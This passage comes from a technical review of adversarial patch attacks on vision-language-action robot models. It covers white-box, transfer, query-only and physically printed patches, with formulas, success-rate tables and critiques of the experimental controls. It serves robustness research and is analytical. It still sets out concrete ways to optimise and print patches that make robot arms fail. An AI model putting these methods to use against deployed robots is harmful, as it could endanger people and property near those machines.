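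Steering the arm at a chosen speed was harder than stopping it. When Wang and colleagues set the target for x to 0.5 or 1 in either direction, average failure rates were 74% to 88%, compared with 99.5% for a target of zero. At full speed, the output missed the target by more than 0.1 on average, about twice as much as at half speed.

### When feedback corrects an error and when it amplifies it

A NAD of 21% describes one action, while an attempt in LIBERO can last hundreds. Wang and colleagues write that errors in one dimension tend to grow over time. They show paths that drift apart but do not estimate how fast. A simple model makes it clearer what this depends on. Let $e_t$ be the distance between the gripper and where it should be at step $t$. Each step adds a new error $d$ and multiplies the existing error by a factor $a$:

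$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + d, \qquad e_n = d\,\frac{1 - a^n}{1 - a} \quad (a \neq 1).$$

If the gripper starts in the right place, the error develops as follows.

| Steps | a = 0.9 | a = 1 | a = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5d | 10d | 12.6d |
| 50 | 9.95d | 50d | 209d |
| 100 | 10.0d | 100d | 2,610d |

With $a = 0.9$, the total error stays below $10d$ however long the task lasts. With $a = 1.05$, an error of one millimetre per step puts the gripper 21 centimetres off after 50 steps. The calculated error after 100 steps is 2.6 metres, which is further than most arms can reach, so the model must have broken down by then. But after ten steps the two cases differ only by a factor of two, and a short test could easily miss the difference.

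The factor $a$ depends on how the policy responds to its own errors. If the gripper is off target and the policy moves it back by a tenth of the gap at each step, nine tenths of the old error remain and $a$ is 0.9. If the policy makes no correction, $a$ is 1. For $a$ to exceed 1, the response has to increase the error. This can happen when the arm drifts into positions that the demonstrations never covered, where the policy has learned no sensible correction. It can also happen when the error changes the scene, for example when the gripper knocks the mug and sends it rolling.

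The total error also depends on the direction of each new error. Errors in random directions partly cancel, so with $a = 1$ they would typically add up to about $7d$ after 50 steps instead of $50d$. A fixed patch stays in view and may well cause an error in the same direction at every step, in which case the errors would accumulate without cancelling.

A factor below 1 does not make the robot safe, though, because the correction relies on the image that the attacker has altered. Suppose a patch makes the mug appear 30 millimetres to the left of where it is, and the policy closes a tenth of the apparent gap at each step. The first movement is only 3 millimetres wrong, but the feedback, working as intended, eventually brings the gripper to rest 30 millimetres to the left of the mug, which is the $10d$ of the formula. Whether the task fails depends on the grasp, which might tolerate that error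 on a wide bowl but not on a handle.

Feedback can therefore correct errors that the camera shows accurately, such as a slip of the arm, but not an error in reading the image. A more stable representation would reduce $d$ but would not necessarily change $a$, which also depends on the training demonstrations and the physics of the task.

### An attacker who sees only the start

An attacker who optimises a patch on recordings of complete attempts can account for every stage of the task. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (June 2026), the attacker sees only the first 10 to 40 frames of an attempt, which has a limit of 220 to 520 steps, depending on the suite. The patch then stays the same for the rest of the attempt. The attacker still needs the model's attention maps and enough access to optimise the patch.

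The attacker first chooses where to place a patch of 42 × 42 pixels. Attention maps show how strongly each word of the instruction draws on each part of the image, and the patch goes where attention is strongest in the last frame the attacker has seen. The attacker then optimises the patch both to shift the attention of nouns such as "bowl" away from its original locations and to bend the arm's path. To bend the path, the attacker tries 100 possible directions of travel, fits a smooth curve through the path so far and each continuation, and steers the arm towards the direction that would produce the sharpest bend.

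With 30 frames, this patch made OpenVLA fail in 81% of attempts on average, compared with 59% for Wang and colleagues' largest-deviation attack using the same frames and number of optimisation steps. With 10 frames, the failure rates were 59% and 24%. Successful attempts often took longer than usual. On Spatial with 10 frames, a third of attempts failed, and the reported slowdown implies that the rest used about half of the time they normally had to spare.

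The simulated tests don't include failure rates without a patch. The older attack's 24% failure rate is almost exactly OpenVLA's rate with no patch in Wang and colleagues' tests. On the Long suite, the older attack's rate is 12%, far below the 46% that Wang and colleagues measured without any attack, so the two studies must have counted failures differently or tested models of different ability. The comparison also lacks a random patch at the same location. A patch placed where the instruction draws the most attention probably covers part of the object the robot is looking for, and hiding the object would cause some failures whatever the patch contained.

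The recordings give some idea of when errors grow. Under the wrong-direction attack, the robot typically strayed briefly and recovered, as it would with $a$ below 1. With 10 frames, the new patch was least effective on Spatial, where movements are short and tightly constrained and the robot could correct small deviations before the end. With more frames, Goal was the hardest suite to disrupt. On Long, deviations accumulated and attempts often ran out of time. These descriptions of the robot's paths fit the model above, but they don't measure $a$.

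On some suites, the attack did slightly worse when the attacker saw 40 frames instead of 30, apparently because less of the task remained to disrupt. Time would also limit a live attack, since computing a patch took about 50 seconds on an H100, a data-centre graphics card. At six actions a second, a Spatial attempt reaches its limit of 220 steps in 37 seconds, so the robot would finish before the patch was ready. A simulator can pause while the patch is computed, but outside simulation the method makes more sense against a robot that repeats the same task.

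### Do policies with continuous actions hold up better?

All the OpenVLA attacks above exploit a model that chooses between bins. π0 and its successor π0.5 instead produce continuous movements by *flow matching*, a close relative of diffusion. Early results, including the older patch's failure to harm π0, suggested that these models were much harder to fool.

A flow-matching model starts with random numbers and moves them towards a sequence of actions in small steps, ten in this case. At each step, the network looks at the current numbers and the camera images and outputs a velocity $v$:

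$$A^{\tau + 0.1} = A^{\tau} + 0.1\, v(A^{\tau}, \text{images}).$$

Suppose one of the numbers starts at −0.5 and the right action is 0.3. The ideal velocity is 0.8, and ten steps of 0.08 reach the target. If an attacker changes only the first velocity, by 0.2, the number is off by 0.02 after that step. The network computes the next velocity from this shifted point, so the error may shrink or grow over the other nine steps, as it can from one decision to the next in the closed loop.

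*DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026) uses this structure for an attack. Tae and Lee optimised a patch on 696 recorded frames from the robot's wrist camera to change the first velocity as much as possible. For π0, the patch measures 32 × 32 pixels, 2% of the wrist image, and covers part of the gripper. For π0.5, the patch had to be 64 × 64 pixels. They optimised each patch on the Spatial suite only and used it unchanged on all four suites.

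The next table shows how much of the normal success rate each attack removed, averaged over the suites. For example, a drop from 95% to 19% would count as 80%. Without a patch, π0 succeeded in 95.0% of attempts and π0.5 in 97.3%. The feature attack, which is designed to push the encoder's features away from their normal values, used a patch of 64 × 64 pixels on both models.

| Attack | π0: success removed | π0: NAD | π0.5: success removed | π0.5: NAD |
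|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random patch | 3.7% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 2.7% |
| Largest deviation | 13.2% | 4.3% | 30.5% | 3.9% |
| Feature attack | 25.3% | 5.4% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| DRIFT | 99.8% | 8.5% | 99.3% | 20.0% |

Flow matching resists attacks designed for other models but gives no protection against attacks designed for it. Chen and colleagues' 2024 results on diffusion policies had already suggested this.

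Even the resistance to older attacks may be partly luck. On π0.5's Spatial suite, the older largest-deviation attack removed 34.7% of successes on average, with a standard deviation of 46.2 across three random starts. Those figures fit one start that broke every task and two that each broke about 2%, and an attacker needs only one start that works. The Object suite has the same pattern.

On π0.5, the feature attack did less harm than a random patch. Truly stable representations would stop DRIFT too, because the image can affect the action only through the model's internal features. But a test that measures only how far those features move on average could miss the few directions in which a small shift changes what the robot does.

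### Why one step was enough

Optimising the patch against more steps made it weaker. A patch optimised against the first three steps removed 77.5% of π0's successes, but one optimised against all ten removed only 14.9%, close to the 13.2% of the largest-deviation attack, which also backpropagates through all ten. Tae and Lee attribute this to conflicting gradients. The change to the patch that most disturbs the first velocity partly opposes the change that most disturbs the last, so their sum is weak. When they removed the conflicting parts with a standard technique, the three-step and five-step attacks reached 100%, but the ten-step attack rose only to 30.9%. Conflicting gradients therefore seem to explain only part of the ten-step attack's weakness.

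Optimising the patch against any one of the first six steps made nearly every task fail, while optimising against any one of the last four had almost no effect. Tae and Lee chose the first step because it takes the least computation. To test whether an early error grows by itself, they included the patch in the network's input image at one step and used clean images at the others. The deviation shrank at first and then grew about threefold. In the actual attack, the patch stays in the image for all ten steps.

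The robot's behaviour explains how a NAD of only 8.5% can accompany near-total failure. In the five attempts that Tae and Lee traced, the patched robot closed its gripper after 3.8 steps on average, compared with about 46 for the unpatched robot. The arm kept moving, but its closest distance to the object averaged 18.6 centimetres. If NAD averages all seven numbers, completely reversing the gripper command and leaving the other six correct would give only 14%.

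Feedback may also not correct a gripper that closes too early. The policy receives the state of the arm and gripper along with the images, and in the demonstrations a closed gripper usually means the robot has already picked something up. A policy that learned this association would move on to the next stage instead of opening the gripper and trying again. Tae and Lee don't test this explanation, but it fits an arm that moves through the scene holding nothing. π0 also carries out five actions before it processes new images, which gives it fewer chances to detect a mistake.

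A single test setting can change how robust the model appears. When Tae and Lee limited how far the patch's pixels could depart from plain grey, the patch removed at most 8.2% of successes at a limit of 0.05 and 97% at a limit of 0.1, so testing only up to 0.05 would have made π0 look robust. The attack also has weaknesses. JPEG compression at quality 50 reduced its effect to 2%, although optimising the patch with the compression included brought it back to 28.7%. A patch made for one of the two models had little effect on the other.

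All the DRIFT results come from simulations in which the attacker had full access to the model and pasted a patch into the same place in every wrist-camera image. A real sticker on the gripper would keep roughly that position, because the camera moves with the hand. Tae and Lee did not print one, so the effects of lighting, printed colours and the moving fingers are unknown.

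## Attacks on robot models the attacker cannot inspect

A company that keeps the parameters of its fine-tuned robot model private may still be vulnerable to attack. DRIFT's patches barely transferred between π0 and π0.5, but some patches made on a similar open model, the surrogate, transfer much better. Other attacks need only the actions that the private model returns.

### Attacking the encoder alone

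A patch that attacks a model's actions can exploit a weakness anywhere between the input image and the robot's movement. If the weakness is in the last layers, the patch won't work against a model with different last layers.

Suppose an encoder produces two features. The surrogate's movement depends only on the first, and the victim's only on the second. An attack on the surrogate's movement might shift the features by (3, 0), which leaves the victim's movement unchanged. An attack that pushes the features as far as possible might shift them by (2, 2). This changes the surrogate's movement less, but it also changes the victim's.

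Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, built the *embedding disruption patch attack* (EDPA), which requires the encoder's parameters but not those of the language model behind it. The attack optimises a patch for two goals at once.

The first goal is to make the features of each image square unrecognisable. Let $p_i$ be the features of square $i$ in the clean image and $p'_i$ its features once the patch is in view. The attacker maximises

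$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\cos(p_i,p'_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(p_i,p'_j)/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the formula separates similar from dissimilar squares. Take two squares and $\tau = 0.1$. If a square has a similarity of 0.9 with its own patched version and 0.3 with the other one, its term is 0.002. If the patch changes these similarities to 0.5 and 0.6, so that the square now looks more like its neighbour than like itself, the term rises to 1.3.

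The second goal concerns the instruction. EDPA computes the similarity between every image square and every word, and rewards any change in it. If the square that shows the bowl had a similarity of 0.4 with the word "bowl" and the patch reduces it to 0.1, the attacker gains 0.3 for that pair. An increase would count just as much. (The paper prints the two formulas under each other's headings.)

The table shows average success rates over the four LIBERO suites, with 500 attempts per suite and three random seeds. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also use a wrist camera, so for these models Xu and colleagues put a separate patch in each camera's image.

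| Model | No patch | Random patch | EDPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 74.7% | 53.3% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.2% | 85.7% | 35.2% |
| π0 | 85.4% | 80.6% | 53.9% |

"Model-agnostic" in the title refers to the method rather than the patch. Xu's group computed a new patch for each model from that model's own encoder, so these figures show what an attacker could do to a company that used a public encoder unchanged and kept everything else secret. They don't measure whether a patch made for one model works on another.

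### From OpenVLA to its relatives

Lu and colleagues did test whether their attack, UPA-RFAS, transfers to other models. It also starts from the features. One term increases the distance between clean and patched features, and a contrastive term like EDPA's turns the patched features away from the clean ones. Three additions are meant to make the patch depend less on the surrogate model.

- Before each round, the attacker adds faint noise to the image, at most 2/255 per pixel value, chosen to *weaken* the patch. The patch then has to work in spite of it. This imitates a surrogate that has learned to resist attacks, because earlier work on image classifiers found that adversarial examples made on such models transfer better. Actually retraining a VLA model that way would take too much data and computation.
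- An attention term draws the most influential words of the instruction towards the patch and away from the objects.
- A semantic term makes the patch's features resemble phrases such as "pick up" or "left", and pushes them away from the meaning of the current instruction.

The surrogate was OpenVLA fine-tuned for the Long suite. The researchers made 100 attempts per suite for each victim model. The table compares average success rates with those under the most damaging of six patches made with Wang and colleagues' action-based objectives.

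| Model under attack | No patch | Best action-based patch | UPA-RFAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (white-box) | 76.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 98.25% | 41.25% | 5.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per suite | 97% | 60.75% | 43.5% |
| π0 | 92% | 88.5% | 86% |

The two kinds of attack work equally well when the attacker has full access to the model. They differ only on models the attacker hasn't seen, as the example with two features would suggest. But action-based patches do transfer to models closely related to the surrogate. On Long, the suite for which the surrogate was trained, four of the six older patches cut the matching OpenVLA-OFT model's success rate to 3% or 4%, as did UPA-RFAS.

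Most of the attack's added components seem to matter little. Lu and colleagues made patches on a version of OpenVLA trained on real-robot recordings and tested them in simulation on the four separate OpenVLA-OFT models. Under the full attack, the robot succeeded in 61.5% of attempts. Without the feature terms, it succeeded in 85.75%, so the patch lost most of its effect. Removing the noise, the attention term or the semantic term changed the success rate by at most two points, which is within chance variation for 400 attempts.

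These transfer tests have no random-patch control. This probably doesn't change the conclusion for OpenVLA-OFT, because Xu and colleagues' random patches lowered that model's success rate by only about 11 points. It does change the conclusion for π0, because their random patches lowered its success rate by about 5 points and UPA-RFAS lowered it by 6, so there is little sign that any adversarial effect transferred from OpenVLA. A test of patch size also lacks this control. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 80% to 21% as the patch grew from 3% to 10% of the image, but a larger patch hides more of the scene as well as giving the attacker more pixels.

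The two groups explain the patches' appearance differently. Action-based patches often resemble a robot gripper, which Lu and colleagues read as a sign that the patches have overfitted to one model. Xu and colleagues also found arm-like patterns in their encoder patches, most clearly for OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT. They suspect that the encoder has overfitted to the robot's arm, which appears in nearly every training image. If they are right, an arm-like pattern should help a patch transfer between models trained on similar recordings, but nobody has tested this directly.

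### What similar features do and don't guarantee

To see why a shift in one model's features might also appear in another's, Lu and colleagues ran the same images through the surrogate and a victim model, then fitted a linear map from the surrogate's features to the victim's. The map explained about 65% of the variation in the victim's features. Some combinations of features matched almost perfectly, while others had no counterpart.

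From this they derive a lower bound. Let $\Delta z$ be the shift that the patch causes in the surrogate's features and $\Delta g$ the shift in the victim's. If the victim's features are a linear map $A$ of the surrogate's plus a remainder, and the patch changes the remainder by at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$\|\Delta g\| \ge \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta z\| - \varepsilon.$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ scales the length of any vector. If this factor is 0.5, the surrogate's features shift by 10 and the remainder is 2, then the victim's features must shift by at least 3.

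The bound is weaker than it looks because it uses the worst of several thousand directions. If the two models share only some of their feature combinations, $A$ shrinks the rest almost to zero, so the factor is close to zero and the bound doesn't guarantee any meaningful shift. The measurement supports only a more modest claim, that a shift along the shared directions should carry over. A shift in the features also may not change the action, as the feature attack on π0.5 showed.

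Suppose a company retrains its encoder so that a patch barely moves its features, making $\Delta g$ small. If the patch still moves the surrogate's features a long way, then by the inequality either the factor is tiny or $\varepsilon$ is large. A stable encoder therefore can't remain closely aligned with an unstable one on altered images, even if the two agree on ordinary ones.

Failed transfer is poor evidence of a stable representation, because an encoder can diverge from the surrogate and remain just as fragile in other directions. π0.5, for example, withstood most older patches but not DRIFT.

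The surrogate can also be a vision-language model, since developers usually build VLA models by fine-tuning a public one. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) reports that a patch made on this ancestor alone can disrupt several of its descendants. The attack works best when the robot model keeps the ancestor's representation and reads actions directly from it. It is less effective when fine-tuning has substantially changed the representation, and it is weak against models like π0.5 that compute the action in repeated steps. The attacker also has to know the right ancestor, so a company gains some protection by not naming it, but only while the ancestor stays secret. Hardening the ancestor's encoder could benefit every model built on it, provided fine-tuning preserves the improvement.

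### Between models with different designs

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the hardest transfer tests so far in *One Patch, Many Policies*. Their surrogate, FastWAM, is a *world action model*, a type of policy that learns to predict how the scene will change as well as how to act. Two of the four victims, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy, are also world action models. The other two are OpenVLA-OFT and π0.

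The attack, called OAPA, targets the last features the model computes before it produces movements. FastWAM plans 32 steps at a time and has one list of features, or *hidden token*, for each step. The attacker runs the model on the clean and the patched images with the same instruction, robot state and starting noise, so any difference between the hidden tokens comes from the patch. The attacker then optimises the patch to make this difference as large as possible. Because the attack needs no target movement, the same patch can be used for ten tasks that require quite different motions.

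Liu and colleagues measured the difference in two ways and made a separate patch for each. *Relative RMS* divides the size of the change by the size of the clean features. *Cosine distance* measures only the change in direction. If the patch doubles every feature, the relative RMS is 1 and the cosine distance is 0. If it rotates the feature vector by 60 degrees without changing its length, the relative RMS is still 1, but the cosine distance is 0.5.

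The researchers optimised both patches on the Long suite, then tested them unchanged on all four suites. Each patch is a flat sheet, 25 centimetres square, lying under the first object the robot has to move. The simulator renders it in the correct perspective for both cameras and lets objects cover it. The next table gives average success rates over 400 attempts per model and condition. The last two columns are differences in percentage points.

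| Model | No patch | Random patch | OAPA, RMS | OAPA, cosine | Lost to random patch | Further lost to RMS patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (surrogate) | 95.5% | 62.25% | 35.25% | 32.5% | 33.25 | 27 |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92.25% | 41.75% | 36.75% | 6.75 | 50.5 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86% | 41.25% | 38.75% | 12.5 | 44.75 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 49.25% | 50% | 8.75 | 38.25 |
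| π0 | 93% | 76.25% | 24.25% | 26% | 16.75 | 52 |

FastWAM's own result looks like a strong white-box attack, but more than half of the drop is there with a sheet of random colours. On LaWAM, random colours do little and nearly all of the damage depends on the pattern. Reading only the no-patch and attack columns, one would conclude that the attack is somewhat stronger on its own surrogate than on LaWAM. After subtracting the random patch, it is considerably stronger on LaWAM. (The subtraction assumes that the optimised sheet would also have caused the failures that the random one did, which is plausible but not certain.)

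The effect of the patches also varied widely between suites, which the averages don't show. On Object, FastWAM succeeded in 69% of attempts with the random patch and 10% with the RMS patch. On Spatial, the figures were 55% and 58%, so the optimised pattern did no more harm than random colours, even though the attacker had full access to the model. For Cosmos Policy and OpenVLA-OFT, success rates on Spatial were also less than ten percentage points lower with the RMS patch than with the random one.

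The patch's position mattered about as much as its content. When Liu and colleagues moved the RMS patch from under the object to the lower right of the table, LaWAM's success rate rose from 41.75% to 91.25%, about the same as with a random patch under the object. This may be partly because a patch under the object fills much of the wrist camera's view as the gripper approaches, but they didn't test this.

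The attacker can also choose which part of a task fails by changing where the patch goes. In six tasks with two objects, the researchers put the patch under the second object. Across all five models, the robot completed 10 of 300 attempts with the RMS patch and 7 with the cosine patch. In about nine out of ten failures, it had already handled the first object correctly. The test did not include a random patch for comparison, so part of the effect may again come from placing any unfamiliar sheet there.

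For comparison, Liu and colleagues adapted four earlier attacks to FastWAM, with the same patch size and position. DRIFT transferred best, leaving the four victims with average success rates between 35% and 56%, compared with 49% to 81% under UPA-RFAS. DRIFT isn't a feature attack, which complicates the idea that feature attacks transfer and action attacks don't. Transfer may depend on how narrowly the attacker defines the error. DRIFT optimizes for any large change in the first step of the movement computation, while many of the older attacks optimized for a particular wrong action. OAPA goes slightly further than DRIFT by also rewarding feature changes that don't alter what FastWAM's output layer produces but might affect another model.

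π0 gave way much more easily here than it had to patches from OpenVLA. FastWAM may resemble π0 more closely than OpenVLA does, or the larger sheet under the object may make the difference. Both changed at once, so the results can't separate them.

All five models perform well on LIBERO, and they presumably learned it from the same or very similar demonstrations, with the same simulated arm, cameras and objects. Shared training data could give them the same weaknesses even if their encoders differ. An attacker who targets a company's private robot would not have that advantage. Making an OAPA patch requires no access to the victim model, but it does require an open surrogate, a simulator, the camera's parameters, the depth of the scene and the positions of the objects.

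### Noise that nobody optimised

An attacker may not need a surrogate model if a random sheet of colours can reduce a model's successes by a third. *VLA-Fool*, the test suite used in *When Alignment Fails*, treats six kinds of random noise as black-box attacks on OpenVLA. These attacks require no knowledge of the model, only the ability to alter the camera images.

The effect of noise depends heavily on the task. With Gaussian noise, OpenVLA succeeded in 79% of attempts on the Spatial suite and 81% on Goal, close to what Wang and colleagues measured without an attack. On Object, it succeeded in only 13%, compared with the 88% they measured without an attack. Five of the six kinds of noise did the most damage on Object, where the robot has to pick out one item among several. Averages over the suites, such as the 48% failure rate for Gaussian noise, therefore don't describe any single suite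 well.

The comparison with Wang's group is only rough. *When Alignment Fails* gives no results without noise, and it capped every attempt at 200 steps, fewer than LIBERO tests normally allow, so some attempts, especially on Long, may have failed because they ran out of time. The number of attempts was also small. The percentages are consistent with 42 attempts on Spatial and Goal, 30 on Object and 24 on Long. For speckle noise, the text reports an average failure rate of 83.3%, but the table gives 53.8%, which agrees with the four suite results.

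Strictly speaking, these tests measure robustness to bad images. They show that OpenVLA is fragile, but they do not involve searching for its weak points.

### Learning from the robot's actions

A query-based attack uses trial and error instead of gradients. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes one called DURA. The attacker submits images and instructions to the victim model and sees only the actions it returns. The attacker tries to make the robot carry out a chosen action, such as standing still, whenever the patch is in view.

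DURA starts from an ordinary picture and alters it through an image-generating diffusion model, so that the result still looks natural. At each stage, the attacker tries $K$ random variations $\epsilon_k$ of the picture's compressed form, pastes each result into recorded frames and queries the victim. The loss $L_k$ is the squared distance between the returned action and the chosen one. An average over all the variations then takes the place of the gradient:

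$$g = \frac{c}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(L_k - b)\,\epsilon_k,$$

where $c$ is a scaling factor and $b$ is a reference value, for example the average loss. The attacker steps in the direction of $-g$. If a variation brings the action closer to the target than average, $L_k - b$ is negative and the step goes towards that variation. If it makes the action worse, the step goes away from it.

Han's group used the unaltered picture as a control. They also ran the same kind of search directly on the pixels with the same number of queries. The figures are average success rates, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

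| Condition | OpenVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 76.5% | 85.5% |
| Unaltered picture | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| Pixel search | 57.7% | 68.7% |
| UPA-RFAS (transfer) | – | 74% |
| DURA, queries only | 14% | 0% |

On OpenVLA, the pixel search did hardly any more damage than the unaltered picture. DURA probably does so much more damage with the same number of queries because a search through natural-looking pictures has far fewer directions to try. UPA-RFAS reduced the performance of π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that outputs its actions as tokens, by only about five points more than the unaltered picture did, which is consistent with its weak result on π0.

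The no-patch figures for OpenVLA match Wang and colleagues' to the decimal in every suite, so Han and colleagues appear to have copied them. The 16-point gap between no patch and the unaltered picture may therefore partly reflect differences between two test set-ups. The comparison between DURA and the unaltered picture doesn't have this problem.

DURA needs no surrogate, but by default it queries the target model 2,048 times for each of 100 updates, or 204,800 times per patch. At OpenVLA's speed of about six actions a second, that would take nine and a half hours, and several times longer if each variation has to be tried on more than one frame. With 128 queries per update, the failure rate was 49%, compared with 100% with 2,048. These figures probably cover only the Spatial suite, where the failure rate was already 27% with the unaltered picture.

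An attacker could not collect that many answers by holding pictures in front of a working robot. The attacker needs a copy of the model that can be run but not inspected, or an online service that accepts arbitrary images and returns actions. The operator of such a service could limit the number of requests or look for long series of nearly identical frames. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* points out that monitoring requests does not help against transfer attacks, because the attacker never queries the target model while making the patch.

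## Printed patches and textured objects seen by a moving camera

Most of the patches described so far existed only in software, which pasted or rendered them into the robot's image. One exception was the patch Wang and colleagues tried on a physical arm, where it caused far fewer failures than in simulation. The printer, lighting, lens, sensor and image-resizing software each change a printed patch before it reaches the network.

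### From print to pixels

A fine perturbation of the whole image is the more delicate kind. An attacker can't lay one over a scene, but can print an altered photograph and hold it in front of the camera. The perturbation relies on each tiny change matching the sign of its pixel's weight, as in the linear example given earlier. Suppose the print appears one pixel to the left of where the attacker planned. Each change then meets its neighbour's weight, and if neighbouring weights are unrelated, the perturbation does no more than random noise. (In real networks they are partly related, so the loss is less complete.)

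Blur and resizing do similar damage because they average neighbouring pixels, and an increase next to an equal decrease cancels when averaged. Resizing a 720-row camera image to a 224-row model input combines about three rows into one. Random errors from sensor noise mostly cancel in the sum and leave the aligned pattern in place. A printing error that shifts all colours equally also preserves the differences between neighbouring pixels.

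The early experiments fit this account. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) describes a test in which altered photographs still fooled a classifier after they were printed and rephotographed. But the camera faced the page almost squarely, and software used printed markers to warp and crop each picture back into alignment. In other tests, small changes of viewpoint often removed the effect.

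A patch doesn't depend on exact alignment in this way, since it can use strong colours over areas many pixels wide. Its weakness is that it occupies only part of the image. At twice the distance it covers a quarter as many pixels, and a flat patch turned 60 degrees away from the camera shows half its area. An object in front of the patch may hide all of it, but would hide only part of a full-image perturbation.

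In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) measured several of these effects on an object detector, a network that finds and labels objects in an image. They printed a patch on ordinary paper, placed it in an indoor scene with objects such as a cup, a bottle and a tennis racket, and then tried to reproduce each change digitally.

| Change | Printed patch | Digital patch |
|---|---|---|
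| Tilting away from the camera | Works up to about 40° | Works up to about 40° |
| Turning within its own plane | Fails beyond about 20° | Fails beyond about 20° |
| Smaller size | Weaker | Weaker |
| Brighter light, fixed exposure | Fails once the image overexposes | No change |
| Dimmer light | Little change | No change |
| Coloured light | Fails at hues of 200–300° | Slight change at 150–200° |
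| Blur | – | Fails once enough detail is gone |

Changes in geometry affected the printed and digital patches similarly, although the digital patch was stronger throughout. Changes in lighting were harder to reproduce digitally. Overexposure removes a pattern because all pixels above the sensor's limit turn the same white. For coloured light, Schack and colleagues trained a small network to find the digital colour changes that best matched their photographs. Even so, in one matched pair the detector scored 0.4 under the real lamp and 0.14 on the digital copy. Lower scores mean a stronger patch, so testing only the digital copy would have overestimated the patch's strength under the real lamp.

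The limits also depend on the object. A second patch, designed to hide one object at a time, reduced the detector's confidence in the tennis racket from 0.92 to 0.13 when it faced the camera. Tilting the patch by 30 degrees raised the confidence to 0.60 in one direction and 0.77 in the other. These experiments used one scene and two versions of one detector, so the exact angles probably don't apply to robot policies.

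### Optimising for many views at once

Athalye and colleagues made the changes part of the attack. Let $t$ be one way in which the scene might turn the designed pattern $x'$ into an image, such as a particular rotation, distance and brightness, and let $T$ be the distribution of such changes that the attacker expects. With *expectation over transformation* (EOT), the attacker optimises the average result over that distribution:

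$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x'))\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),\,t(x))\big].$$

Here $P$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen label, $d$ measures how different the altered and original patterns look after the same change, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to that difference.

Suppose pattern A gets a probability of 99% from the front and 1% from the side, and pattern B gets 60% from both. An attacker who optimises for the front view alone would choose A. The average log-probability is −2.3 for A and −0.5 for B, so an attacker using EOT would choose B. The logarithm falls steeply near zero, so high confidence in one view can't make up for complete failure in another.

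An attacker can't compute the average over every possible view, so they sample new views at each step and average the gradients. For a flat patch, a few simple image operations are enough to simulate these views. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019) describes rotating the patch randomly by up to 20 degrees in either direction, randomly changing its size, brightness and contrast, and adding random noise.

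A solid object requires a renderer, but the mathematics is still simple. Once the pose and the light are fixed, each pixel of the picture is a weighted sum of points on the object's texture plus a constant:

$$t(x') = Mx' + b.$$

The matrix $M$ records which texture points each pixel shows, and the attacker uses it to convert the gradient for the image into a gradient for the texture. Athalye's group optimised textures for a turtle and a baseball this way and 3D-printed the objects in colour. The printed colours were visibly wrong and varied from print to print, so the group included colour errors in $T$, multiplying each colour channel by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3, and varied the brightness between half and double.

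A printed turtle and a printed baseball, both with altered textures, were each photographed 100 times from many sides. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle, as the attacker intended, in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and was right in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso, also the attacker's choice, in 59 photographs, gave another wrong label in 31 and was right in 10. It labelled unaltered prints correctly every time.

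EOT does not guarantee that an attack will work from views outside the chosen distribution. In the turtle tests, the simulated camera distance varied only between 2.5 and 3.0 units, whereas a camera on a robot's wrist may approach from most of a metre away to a few centimetres. Allowing for more variation generally requires a more visible pattern.

### Why a pattern flickers

The classifier labeled the baseball correctly in 10 of 100 photographs. A robot that takes several pictures a second would therefore get some correct labels among the wrong ones.

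One reason is that ordinary optimisation can end in a *sharp minimum*, where a pattern works very well exactly as designed but loses its effect after a tiny change. Let $d$ be the size of an unplanned change to the pattern's pixels, such as from sensor noise or spreading ink. Suppose one pattern has a loss of $0.1 + 50d^2$ and another $0.3 + 2d^2$, and the attack works when the loss is below 0.5. With no change, the first pattern has the lower loss. In a frame where $d = 0.05$, its loss is 0.23 and it still works, but if $d$ is 0.1 in the next frame, its loss is 0.6 and it fails. The second pattern works in both frames.

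An attacker can search for the flatter kind with *sharpness-aware minimisation*, a general technique for training networks. At each step, the attacker finds the small change $\epsilon$ that would weaken the pattern $\delta$ most, then improves the pattern in spite of it:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\max_{\|\epsilon\|_2\le\rho} L(\delta+\epsilon,\,t)\Big].$$

The average over $t$ covers large changes of view, and the inner maximum covers small disturbances up to size $\rho$. One extra gradient calculation approximates the worst $\epsilon$ well. The noise that Lu and colleagues added to make patches transfer between models works on the same principle. The attacker can also penalise colours that the printer can't reproduce and sharp contrasts between neighbouring pixels, which motion blur would erase.

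Flicker weakens an attack on a controller but doesn't necessarily stop it. The earlier patch made a mug appear 30 millimetres from its true position. If that patch works in every second frame and the policy closes a tenth of the apparent gap at each step, the gripper ends up about 15 millimetres off instead of 30. Longer runs of clean frames help the robot more, since seven in a row remove about half of the accumulated error. But some policies carry out several actions before they process a new image, so one misread frame affects all of them, and a single wrong command at the wrong moment can make a gripper drop something.

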